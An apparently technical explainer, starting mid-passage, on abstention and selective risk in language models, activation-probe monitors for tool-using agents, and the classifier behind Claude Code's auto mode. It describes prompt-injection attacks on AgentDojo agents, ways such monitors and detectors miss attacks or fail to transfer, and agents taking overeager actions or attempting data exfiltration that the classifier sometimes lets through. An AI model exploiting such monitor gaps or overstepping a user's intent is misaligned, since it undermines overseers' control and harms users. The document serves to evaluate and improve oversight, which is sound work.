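$$p > \frac{b-w}{a-w}.$$

With a = 1, b = 0 and w = −t/(1−t), the right-hand side is *t*. The proposal sets the threshold first and derives the penalty from it.

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but accuracy does not penalize wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26*k* per 100 questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75*k*. o4-mini scores higher only if *k* is below 2/49, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 4%. With a target of 50%, *k* is 1 and the scores are −4 and −51, both lower than the 0 a model would get by declining every question.

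### One point or a curve

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. Because that decision is part of the reply, there is no threshold to adjust afterwards, and each trained model gives one point on the risk-coverage plot. Alternatively, developers can let the model answer every question and withhold answers with low confidence scores. Varying the score threshold gives a whole curve.

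Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared the risks of the two approaches at matched coverage. They set the confidence-score threshold so that the model answered the same share of questions as each trained model did. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory.

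Three ways of training a model to abstain were tested. R-Tuning uses examples to teach the model to state whether it is sure of its answer. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for declining. UCPO is similar but recalculates the reward for declining as training goes on.

For the confidence score, the table uses a probe that reads the model's internal state at the end of an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. The researchers applied it to the original model and to a copy that they had trained only to answer correctly. The figures are averages over the nine pairs of model and question set:

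| Abstention training | Coverage | Its risk | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, −0.5 for declining | 55.4% | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, 0 for declining | 55.8% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, +0.5 for declining | 55.4% | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

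The original model with a probe already has a lower average risk than R-Tuning and UCPO. It beats TruthRL only with the accuracy training as well, and then by just 1.5 points on average, with a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. This lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, where the difference is 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL is ahead by 0.3 points. The 27 comparisons also provide less evidence than 27 independent comparisons would, because they test the same nine pairs three times at almost the same coverage. The study does support the conclusion that a developer can keep an adjustable threshold without accepting a higher risk, at least for small models and short factual questions.

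To find out where TruthRL's advantage over the original model comes from, Zhang and colleagues split the risk into parts. In a slightly simplified form,

$$r = \frac{r_0 - g - w}{c},$$

where *c* is coverage and *r*₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions. The term *g* is the share of questions that training changed from wrong to right, minus the share that it changed from right to wrong. The term *w* is the share on which the system declined and the original model would have been wrong.

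Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a system declines 30, including 24 of those 40. It makes 16 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 23%. If training also corrects a net five answers, 11 errors remain and the risk falls to 16%.

Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong on average. The figure was about the same (84.6%) when questions were declined at the same coverage using semantic entropy, a confidence score based on how much ten extra answers to each question differ in meaning. It was only 59.5% when the score was the average probability of the answer's tokens. A comparison with token probabilities alone would therefore suggest that abstention training had made the model much better at choosing what to decline. Compared with semantic entropy, TruthRL's remaining advantage comes from better answers, which lowered its risk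 by about 5 points.

Accuracy training often made Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities and semantic entropy worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was less affected, probably because the researchers fitted a new one to each trained model, which requires a new set of answers labelled right or wrong.

### Settings that don't move the point

In TruthRL, the reward for declining should control coverage. When right and wrong answers earn +1 and −1, Chow's rule implies that a reward of *b* for declining sets a confidence target of (b+1)/2, so the three rewards in the table correspond to targets of 25%, 50% and 75%. A model that maximised its reward would answer fewer questions as the target rose, but average coverage stayed between 55% and 56%. For Llama on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, coverage even rose from 38% to 46%.

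A model that followed the rule with a target of 75% would have a selective risk of at most 25%. TruthRL's selective risk is higher than that in six of the nine pairs, where the model would have earned more reward by declining every test question.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a wider range of rewards for declining. At −1, declining is rewarded no more than a wrong answer, and the model answers almost everything. At −0.9, coverage drops abruptly, and raising the reward further to 0 changes it only a little and not always in the expected direction. This is probably because the model attempts each question several times during training and learns from the differences in reward, so once it declines on every attempt, it has no differences to learn from.

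Writing a threshold into the prompt takes less work than retraining, but it may not work either. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) asked two open models to write biographies using only information they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident in. They also tried asking the models to revise a finished answer to meet the same thresholds. On 36 biographies, the resulting operating points were close together, and a higher threshold did not consistently lower the risk.

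In this study, coverage is the share of the original answer's information that survives, and risk is the share of claims that an automated fact-checker couldn't support from Wikipedia. Goren and colleagues propose a different method, in which the model gives a confidence for each claim and a program compares it with the threshold. The model then replaces each doubtful claim with a vaguer one, such as a year of birth in place of an exact date. This did move the point, as ten biographies by gpt-oss-120b show:

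| Threshold | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.9% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 76.0% |
| 50 | 83.6% | 70.9% |
| 80 | 75.8% | 64.2% |

If the model's confidences were accurate, at most 20% of the claims left after applying a threshold of 80 would be wrong, but 64% are unsupported. The stated confidences are useful for ranking claims, but they are much higher than the model's actual accuracy. This is also a problem for the stated-confidence rule, because an overconfident model will answer when it shouldn't. An operator with a separate score can avoid this problem by using labelled calibration answers to choose the threshold. When Goren and colleagues did this for a range of target risks, the average risk on new answers was close to each target.

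### AURC and AUGRC

To rank many systems, researchers often reduce each risk-coverage curve to the area under it, called AURC, where lower is better. With *n* test cases, they usually estimate AURC by averaging the selective risk at the *n* possible coverages. In the ten-answer example from the first section, where the wrong answers are in places 5, 8 and 10, this average is 0.128.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to averaging selective risk in this way. At low coverage few cases are accepted, so one confident error produces a very high risk, which the average includes many times. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the total number of cases, as Chow did, and call the area under the new curve AUGRC. In the example, the plain average of this error rate over the ten coverages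 is 0.10.

The two measures differ in how much each wrong answer adds. With ten answers, the amounts are:

| Place of the wrong answer (1 = most confident) | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

AUGRC also has a simple relation to accuracy *a* and to the AUROC of the confidence score as a detector of right answers:

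$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

Better ranking lowers the first term, and an improvement in either quantity always lowers the total. (For the ten answers the formula gives 0.085, because it measures the area under straight lines between the points. The difference from the plain average disappears as the test set grows.)

AURC doesn't have this property. Take two systems that each answer ten questions:

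| System | Places of wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| Y | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

Y gets fewer answers right and ranks them less well, yet its AURC is better. Traub and colleagues found a real case on the image collection CIFAR-10, where one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, largely because of a few very confident errors among 446. Many of the most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labeled, so AURC can magnify mistakes in the test set. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six data sets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the data sets.

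AUGRC is not the better measure for every user, however. Someone who accepts only the three most confident answers gets no errors from Y and one from X, and should choose Y. AUGRC gives little weight to the errors that matter to this person, much as AUROC gives little weight to performance at low false-positive rates. Traub and colleagues intend AUGRC for comparing methods in general. For a particular application, they still use selective risk at a chosen threshold, and they suggest computing AUGRC over only part of the curve if some coverages are irrelevant.

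AURC is also hard to estimate from few cases. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that with unlimited data it equals an average of the errors in which each one has the weight

$$\alpha = -\ln(1-G),$$

where *G* is the share of cases with confidence no higher than that of the error. The weights average 1. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, one at the 99th percentile has 4.6, and there is no upper limit. In a sample of *n* cases, however, the largest possible weight is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 2.7 for eight cases and 7.5 for 1,024. Small samples tend to give the most confident errors too little weight.

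The estimate also depends heavily on whether the sample includes such an error. Moving the wrong answer in place 5 of the ten-answer example to place 1 would raise AURC from 0.128 to 0.337, but AUGRC only from 0.10 to 0.14. Zhou and colleagues divided several test sets into random batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and found that the usual estimate approached the full set's value as the batches grew. They prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to √(ln n/n) or faster. At that rate, going from 100 cases to 10,000 divides the error by about 7.

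### Sending uncertain content to moderators

When a content moderation model declines to answer, it leaves the decision to a person, and some agent guards do the same. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines items from seven safety benchmarks into one test of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. It measures a model's error rate when the model decides only the half of the items it is most confident about. If the model decided a random half instead, its error rate would be the same as on all the items.

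| Model | Error, random half | Error, more confident half | Calibration error | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 0.126 | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 0.168 | 0.082 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 0.197 | 0.137 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.1% | 24.7% | 0.127 | 0.246 |

(The calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.)

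With Qwen2.5-32B, about 84% of the errors fall in the half that goes to moderators. If moderators always decide correctly, they would disagree with the model on roughly 23% of the items they see. Hu ran this model only once and at mixed numerical precision, so left it out of the main ranking. The 4.4% error rate in the other half is based on about 30 errors, so sampling error alone gives a plausible range of 3% to 6%.

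OLMo has almost the same calibration error as Qwen2.5-32B, but it benefits far less from review. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all of a model's confidences by one factor, reduced the calibration error of every general-purpose model by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It did not change the risk-coverage curves, because it keeps the items in the same order.

The choice of confidence score does affect the order. In Hu's test, token probabilities gave a lower AURC than confidence stated in words for all six general-purpose models. Goren and colleagues found the opposite for claims in biographies written by gpt-oss-120b, with 0.44 for stated confidence and 0.52 for the best score based on token probabilities. An operator therefore has to test both on their own task.

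Pooling several benchmarks can make a confidence score look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 5% of items wrong on an easy benchmark and 25% wrong on a hard one of the same size. It is more confident on every easy item than on any hard one, but within each benchmark its confidence is unrelated to its errors. If it answers only the more confident half of the pooled items, it answers the whole easy benchmark and none of the hard one, and the risk falls from 15% to 5%. If it answers the more confident half of each benchmark, the risk stays at 15%. The pooled curve would reflect only the model's ability to tell the benchmarks apart, and in practice moderators would receive every hard item.

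Hu reports that the pooled and per-benchmark risks are broadly similar in Safety-Flag. The models' confidence therefore helps find errors among items of the same kind.

The balanced test set is a more serious limit on using these error rates in practice. Qwen2.5-32B flags 18.6% of harmless items and misses 8.7% of harmful ones, for an overall error rate of about 13.6% when the two are equally common. If only 1% of items were harmful and both rates stayed the same, its overall error rate would rise to 18.5%. OLMo flags 9.8% of harmless items and misses 54.1% of harmful ones, so its overall error rate would fall from 32% to about 10%, lower than Qwen's.

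Selective risk computed by counting errors also treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue that when checking scientific claims, wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly refuting one. They design their decision rules accordingly, but count each mistake as one error in their evaluation. The definition of selective risk allows a different loss for each kind of mistake, so a moderator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm can weight misses ten times as heavily when drawing the curve.

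## Activation monitors for tool-using agents

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a monitor can raise a false alarm at each one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) asks when an activation probe's score can serve as an alarm for such an agent, and distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that a model's internal states contain information about some event. A stronger one is that the states predict the event better than the visible text alone does. The strongest is that an alarm at a fixed threshold catches enough of the events without exceeding a limit on false alarms.

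### Four tests with locked thresholds

Gao tested monitors in four settings:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | What counts as one case |
|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a text is high-stakes | One text |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | One request |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction | Ten attempts at one task |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | All attempts at one type of task |

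The texts in the first setting come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which defines a text as high-stakes if it suggests that a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. AgentDojo simulates an agent that handles a user's email, bank account, Slack messages or travel bookings. An attacker has planted an instruction, known as a prompt injection, in something the agent reads. The monitor gives its score just after the agent reads this text and before it responds. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates customer-management software through a browser.

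In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that reads the visible text, an activation probe, and a joint monitor that combines the two. Gao trained each monitor on one group of cases, then used the harmless cases in a second group to set its thresholds for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence that the true rate would stay within the budget. Everything was then frozen before the test. A case counts as harmless if the predicted event doesn't happen, so the harmless cases on AgentDojo include attempts in which the agent read the planted instruction and ignored it.

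The main results are:

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Detection, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, last-token probe | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
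| AgentDojo, averaging probe | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, probe | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had set a minimum of 80% detection at both budgets, and no monitor reached it.

The averaging probe, which averages the internal states over the whole request, has an AUROC of 0.922 on AgentDojo but detects none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget. These figures don't come from the same ROC curve, because the AUROC is calculated over single attempts and the detection rate over cases of up to ten attempts. Some of the gap may come from this difference in units. The false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% are for the two main monitors, whose AUROCs are only about 0.80.

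Gao also labels the AgentDojo test as having insufficient support, because it has 38 positive cases and the preset minimum was 40. Two more positive cases would hardly matter for the averaging probe. Even if it had caught both, its detection rate would have been only 5%.

Adding internal states to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR. On AgentDojo, adding them brought no measurable improvement, and at the 10% budget the joint monitor and the text monitor caught exactly the same positive cases. Gao therefore accepts the middle claim but not the strongest for Models Under Pressure and LASR, and only the weakest for the two agent benchmarks.

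### One task, many chances to alarm

Suppose a monitor flags 5% of harmless steps, and a harmless task has ten steps. If the alarms are independent, the chance that all ten steps pass is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the monitor interrupts about 40% of harmless tasks. In general, a false-positive rate of *p* per step becomes

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

per task with *n* steps. Alarms within a task are rarely independent, though. Without that assumption, the rate per task can lie anywhere between *p* and *np* (or 1, if *np* is larger):

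| Steps per task | Tasks flagged if steps are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 5–25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5–50% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 5–100% |

The rate is at the bottom of the range if every task that sets off an alarm does so at every step, and at the top if no task sets off more than one. A ROC curve drawn from single steps can't show which case is closer to the truth, however many steps it includes.

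*The Agent Knew* (2026) also tests a readout of internal states on AgentDojo, but scores each tool call separately. At a 10% false-alarm rate on harmless calls, it catches 88% of the calls that follow a planted instruction with one model and 89% with another. These results look much better than Gao's, but at that false-alarm rate a harmless task with five calls would set off at least one alarm 41% of the time if the calls were independent, and between 10% and 50% of the time however they were related. The models also differ, so scoring each call separately isn't the only reason for the gap.

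An operator can avoid the conversion by setting the threshold on whole tasks. For each harmless calibration task, the operator records the highest suspicion score from any step, then sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of these scores exceeds it. This accounts for any dependence between steps. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) used the same principle for mathematical solutions and for conversations with red-teamers, counting one false alarm if any step of a safe output crossed the threshold. Its simple thresholds kept the false-alarm rate within the target.

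*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did the same for agents, using a monitor that reads the record of an agent's actions and predicts whether the run will fail. With a 10% budget, the monitor flagged about 7% to 13% of successful runs across four benchmarks.

A detection rate per task also doesn't show how early the alarm comes. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, a simple anomaly detector in the study by Huang and colleagues caught every failed run, but with an average of only 8% of the run left. A version of their own monitor caught 88%, with an average of 55% of the run left (counting missed runs as zero). The two had similar false-alarm rates, 9% and 11%. An operator who wants to stop an agent before it does damage would probably prefer the second monitor despite its lower detection rate.

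Gao's AgentDojo test treats ten attempts as one unit. This suits a system that may retry a task up to ten times and must carry out a review if any harmless attempt sets off an alarm, but not an agent that tries once or stops at the first alarm. In 31 of the 82 cases, some attempts followed the planted instruction and others didn't, so the same case can produce both a detection and a false alarm.

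The results change a lot with the unit of analysis. When Gao kept only the first attempt at each task and set new thresholds, the text monitor detected 36% of cases (5 of 14) at the 5% budget, compared with 5% when all ten attempts were used. The joint monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% budget was 12% instead of 20%. However, one attempt per task leaves very few cases, and the text monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94% depending on which of the ten attempts was used.

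### Too few cases to fix a threshold

A threshold that flags 5% of the harmless calibration cases will often flag more than 5% of new harmless cases. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and set a 5% threshold on each this way. Only about half of the thresholds had an actual false-positive rate below 5%. To be confident of staying below 5%, the operator needs a stricter threshold and enough harmless cases to set it.

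The strictest threshold that the calibration scores can supply is the highest harmless score among them. Let α be the false-alarm budget. This threshold is too low only if all *m* calibration cases happen to miss the top α of harmless scores. For one case, the chance of missing it is 1 − α, so for *m* independent cases it is (1 − α)^m. If the operator accepts a chance δ of breaking the budget, then

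$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the minimum numbers are:

| False-alarm budget | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

(Tong and colleagues give 45 for the 10% budget, apparently because they swapped two of their examples.) Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as independent cases, so an operator can't reach these numbers by running a few tasks many times.

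ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless calibration cases. With a 10% budget, the chance that even a threshold set at the highest of the 23 scores would exceed the budget is 0.9²³, or 8.9%, which is above the permitted 5%. With a 5% budget, the chance is 31%. The smallest budget that 23 cases can support within the permitted 5% chance is about 12%.

Gao therefore followed the preset rule and set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false-alarm rate on the test was zero, which would make it look like the safest monitor in a table that showed only false alarms, but it also detected nothing. Gao reports the result as an abstention.

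Meeting the minimum only just makes a threshold possible, and that threshold may be much stricter than the budget requires. If an operator uses the *r*th highest of *m* harmless scores, a new harmless case from the same source exceeds it with probability r/(m + 1). For the activation probes (the last-token probe on AgentDojo), this gives:

| Setting | Budget | Calibration cases | Rank of threshold | Expected false alarms | Measured false alarms |
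|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 5% | 69 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| LASR | 5% | 372 | 12 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo | 5% | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 0% |
| Models Under Pressure | 10% | 69 | 3 | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| LASR | 10% | 372 | 28 | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 10% | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 18.7% |

The 64% detection rate on Models Under Pressure comes with a false positive rate below 1%, although the budget allows 5%. With several hundred more calibration cases, the operator could lower the threshold and catch more high-stakes texts within that budget. The published rates don't show how many more.

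### Overlapping scores

LASR already has 372 calibration cases, and more wouldn't help much. At the 5% false-alarm budget, even a threshold without the safety margin would catch only 75% of refusals, because too many harmless requests score as high as the remaining refusals. At the 10% budget, removing the margin would raise detection to 81%, just above Gao's minimum, but the false-alarm rate would be 11.4%.

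Reducing the overlap requires a better score. Schirmer and colleagues compared two scores for detecting wrong mathematical solutions, each at a false-alarm rate of about 30%. A separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the solving model's own token probabilities caught about half.

A score can also improve at the thresholds an operator would use and get worse overall. Gao trained a version of the LASR probe to maximise only the part of the ROC area below a 10% false-positive rate:

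| Training objective | AUROC | False alarms, 10% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.934 | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Area below 10% FPR | 0.918 | 6.7% | 81.1% |

The new version catches more refusals with fewer false alarms, but anyone choosing by AUROC would reject it. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt aimed at the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%. It therefore doesn't show that this kind of training reliably helps.

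The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm. McKenzie and colleagues found that their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried as a monitor. They concluded that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. For the first stage of a cascade, they consider false-positive rates of 20% to 40% usable, and at those rates the probes catch far more high-stakes texts.

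### Thresholds that don't transfer

AgentDojo had enough calibration cases to set a threshold, but the threshold produced too many false positives on the test cases. At the 10% false-positive budget, the last-token probe should have flagged about 5% of the harmless test cases, or 4 of 75, but it flagged 14. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of flagging 14 or more would be about 0.2%. The model was the same throughout, so a model update can't explain the excess. The two sets had different user tasks, and the text monitor also exceeded its budget, which suggests that the change in tasks was responsible rather than something specific to internal states.

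The average over tasks can also hide where the monitor works. At the 5% budget, every detection on AgentDojo was in the Slack tasks. Both of the text monitor's false alarms were also in Slack, where it flagged 14% of the harmless cases.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested transfer directly on AgentDojo with six open models. Their probes flag any tool output that contains a planted instruction, whether or not the agent follows it, and send it to a slower second check. They trained each filter on two applications and tested it on the other two. The threshold flagged 1% of normal tool outputs, either in the training applications or in the new ones. The table gives the median share of successful attacks caught in the new applications:

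| Filter | Threshold from training applications | Threshold from new applications |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 87% |
| Probe with extra harmless examples | 82% | 74% |
| Text filter with the same extra examples | 38% | 87% |

The text filter does as well as the standard probe when the threshold is set using the new application's own traffic, but it catches less than half as many attacks when the threshold is carried over from elsewhere. Resetting the threshold requires only harmless examples, as it does after a model update, but here they have to come from the new application.

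The extra harmless examples address a fault that the usual ROC curve does not show. A detector can score well on the standard test without recognising AgentDojo's planted instructions, because they arrive at predictable moments and usually make the text longer. The probes have AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on that test, but Kale and Vishwanath found that a classifier using only seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output, reaches 0.91 to 0.98.

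To expose this, they compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the planted text. In applications seen during training, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of the twins at the default threshold of 0.5. Probes trained with clean twins and with harmless notices formatted like attacks flagged 17%. The AUROC in the standard test stayed close to 1 throughout, because its harmless cases were too easy to separate from the attacks. When the twins were the only harmless cases, AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.98. Part of that gain came from fitting the classifier differently, which alone raised AUROC to 0.92.

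Testing only at a strict operating point would have hidden most of the same fault, because a threshold that flags only 1% of normal tool outputs is above most of the clean twins' scores but below the scores of most successful attacks. At the default threshold, however, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check, compared with 74,000 for the retrained probe.

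A detector can stay within its false-alarm budget in a new setting and still catch far fewer attacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors that read only text. The one that did best on BIPIA, a benchmark of planted instructions, caught 2% of those in AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate. Another caught 72% in AgentDojo but only 15% in τ-bench, a second agent benchmark. False-positive rates carried over between the two agent benchmarks, so an operator who checked only harmless traffic after such a move would not see that the detector was now missing most attacks.

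## Claude Code's automatic permission check

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the user to approve most of these actions, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of the prompts. The post describes auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

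### Which actions the classifier checks

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check, because that can't change anything. It also skips the check for edits to files inside the project folder, since developers can review those in the project's version history. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

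The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the March post. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tool output because it may contain planted instructions.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. Adding the explanations and tool output made it worse on a test set of real cases. Giving it only the actions, without the user's messages, led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A developer who looked only at misses would have chosen that version.

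The check has two stages. In the first, the classifier is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and gives a one-token verdict. Any action that passes runs immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the same model receives the same material, is instructed to reason carefully, and gives a final verdict. The second stage can therefore only cancel blocks.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, the system ends the run.

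### Two stages, two operating points

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had tried to do more than the user wanted. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts at data exfiltration (sending private data somewhere it shouldn't go).

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
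|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial exfiltration attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cancels about 95% of the false blocks and about 11% of the correct blocks on real overeager actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and ten overeager ones. The first stage alone would catch about nine of the ten and make 850 false blocks, while both stages together would catch about eight and make 40. Keeping the second stage is an easy choice for a product meant to reduce interruptions, but someone whose agent can delete a company's database might prefer the first stage alone.

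With both stages, 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked, so a session with 200 such actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block if the blocks are independent (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). The first stage alone would make 17 false blocks on average, close to the limit of 20 at which the agent has to stop. Anthropic considers the 0.4% rate tolerable because a false block usually leads to just one retry.

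The miss rate on real cases is much less certain than the false-positive rate. Nine misses out of 52 would give 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so the published rates may be averages over several runs. More runs on the same cases would do little to narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from which incidents Anthropic collected. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

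The 1,000 exfiltration attempts give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but only for artificial attempts. Real overeager actions are probably harder to catch because they depend on what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

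The false-positive rate also depends on how a company sets up auto mode. By default, the classifier treats only the working folder and the remote repositories already linked to that folder as trusted. A team that routinely sends code or data to other company systems will see blocks until it lists those systems as trusted, so its false-positive rate could start well above the 0.4% measured on Anthropic's staff.

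### Human reviewers as the comparison

According to the March post, whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who has turned all the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with people clicking through prompts at their usual pace.

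A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode. The published totals determine all four combinations of verdicts:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
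|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6% (943 commands), barely more than auto mode alone. The testers' block rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

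The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the trials used. If there were only a few, the 89% is less certain than 1,053 trials would suggest.

The study compares only detection rates, so a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate on matched harmless commands for either the testers or auto mode. Real use provides some indirect evidence, as people now reject about 3% of permission prompts. If nearly all of those prompts are harmless, the users' false-positive rate can't be much above 3%, compared with the 0.4% reported for auto mode in March. However, these figures come from different people and different actions, and Anthropic had changed the classifier in between.

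Still, the missing rate probably wouldn't reverse the result. Suppose people flag 3% of harmless commands and 13.6% of dangerous ones, and scores for both kinds are normally distributed with equal spread. To catch 89% of dangerous commands without getting better at telling the two kinds apart, they would have to block about two thirds of the harmless ones. If they flag only 1% of harmless commands, they would still have to block about half. An agent could hardly work under such a check. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, only about 10% of sessions include any block at all. Auto mode must therefore be better than these testers at separating dangerous commands from harmless ones, not just stricter.

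The Gusto figure can't show how often auto mode is wrong, however, because it counts correct and mistaken blocks together.

### Flagged sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

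These percentages don't show how often sessions were flagged in each mode. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, with 1,000 flagged under manual approval and 3,000 under auto mode, the published rates would give 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the tester study.

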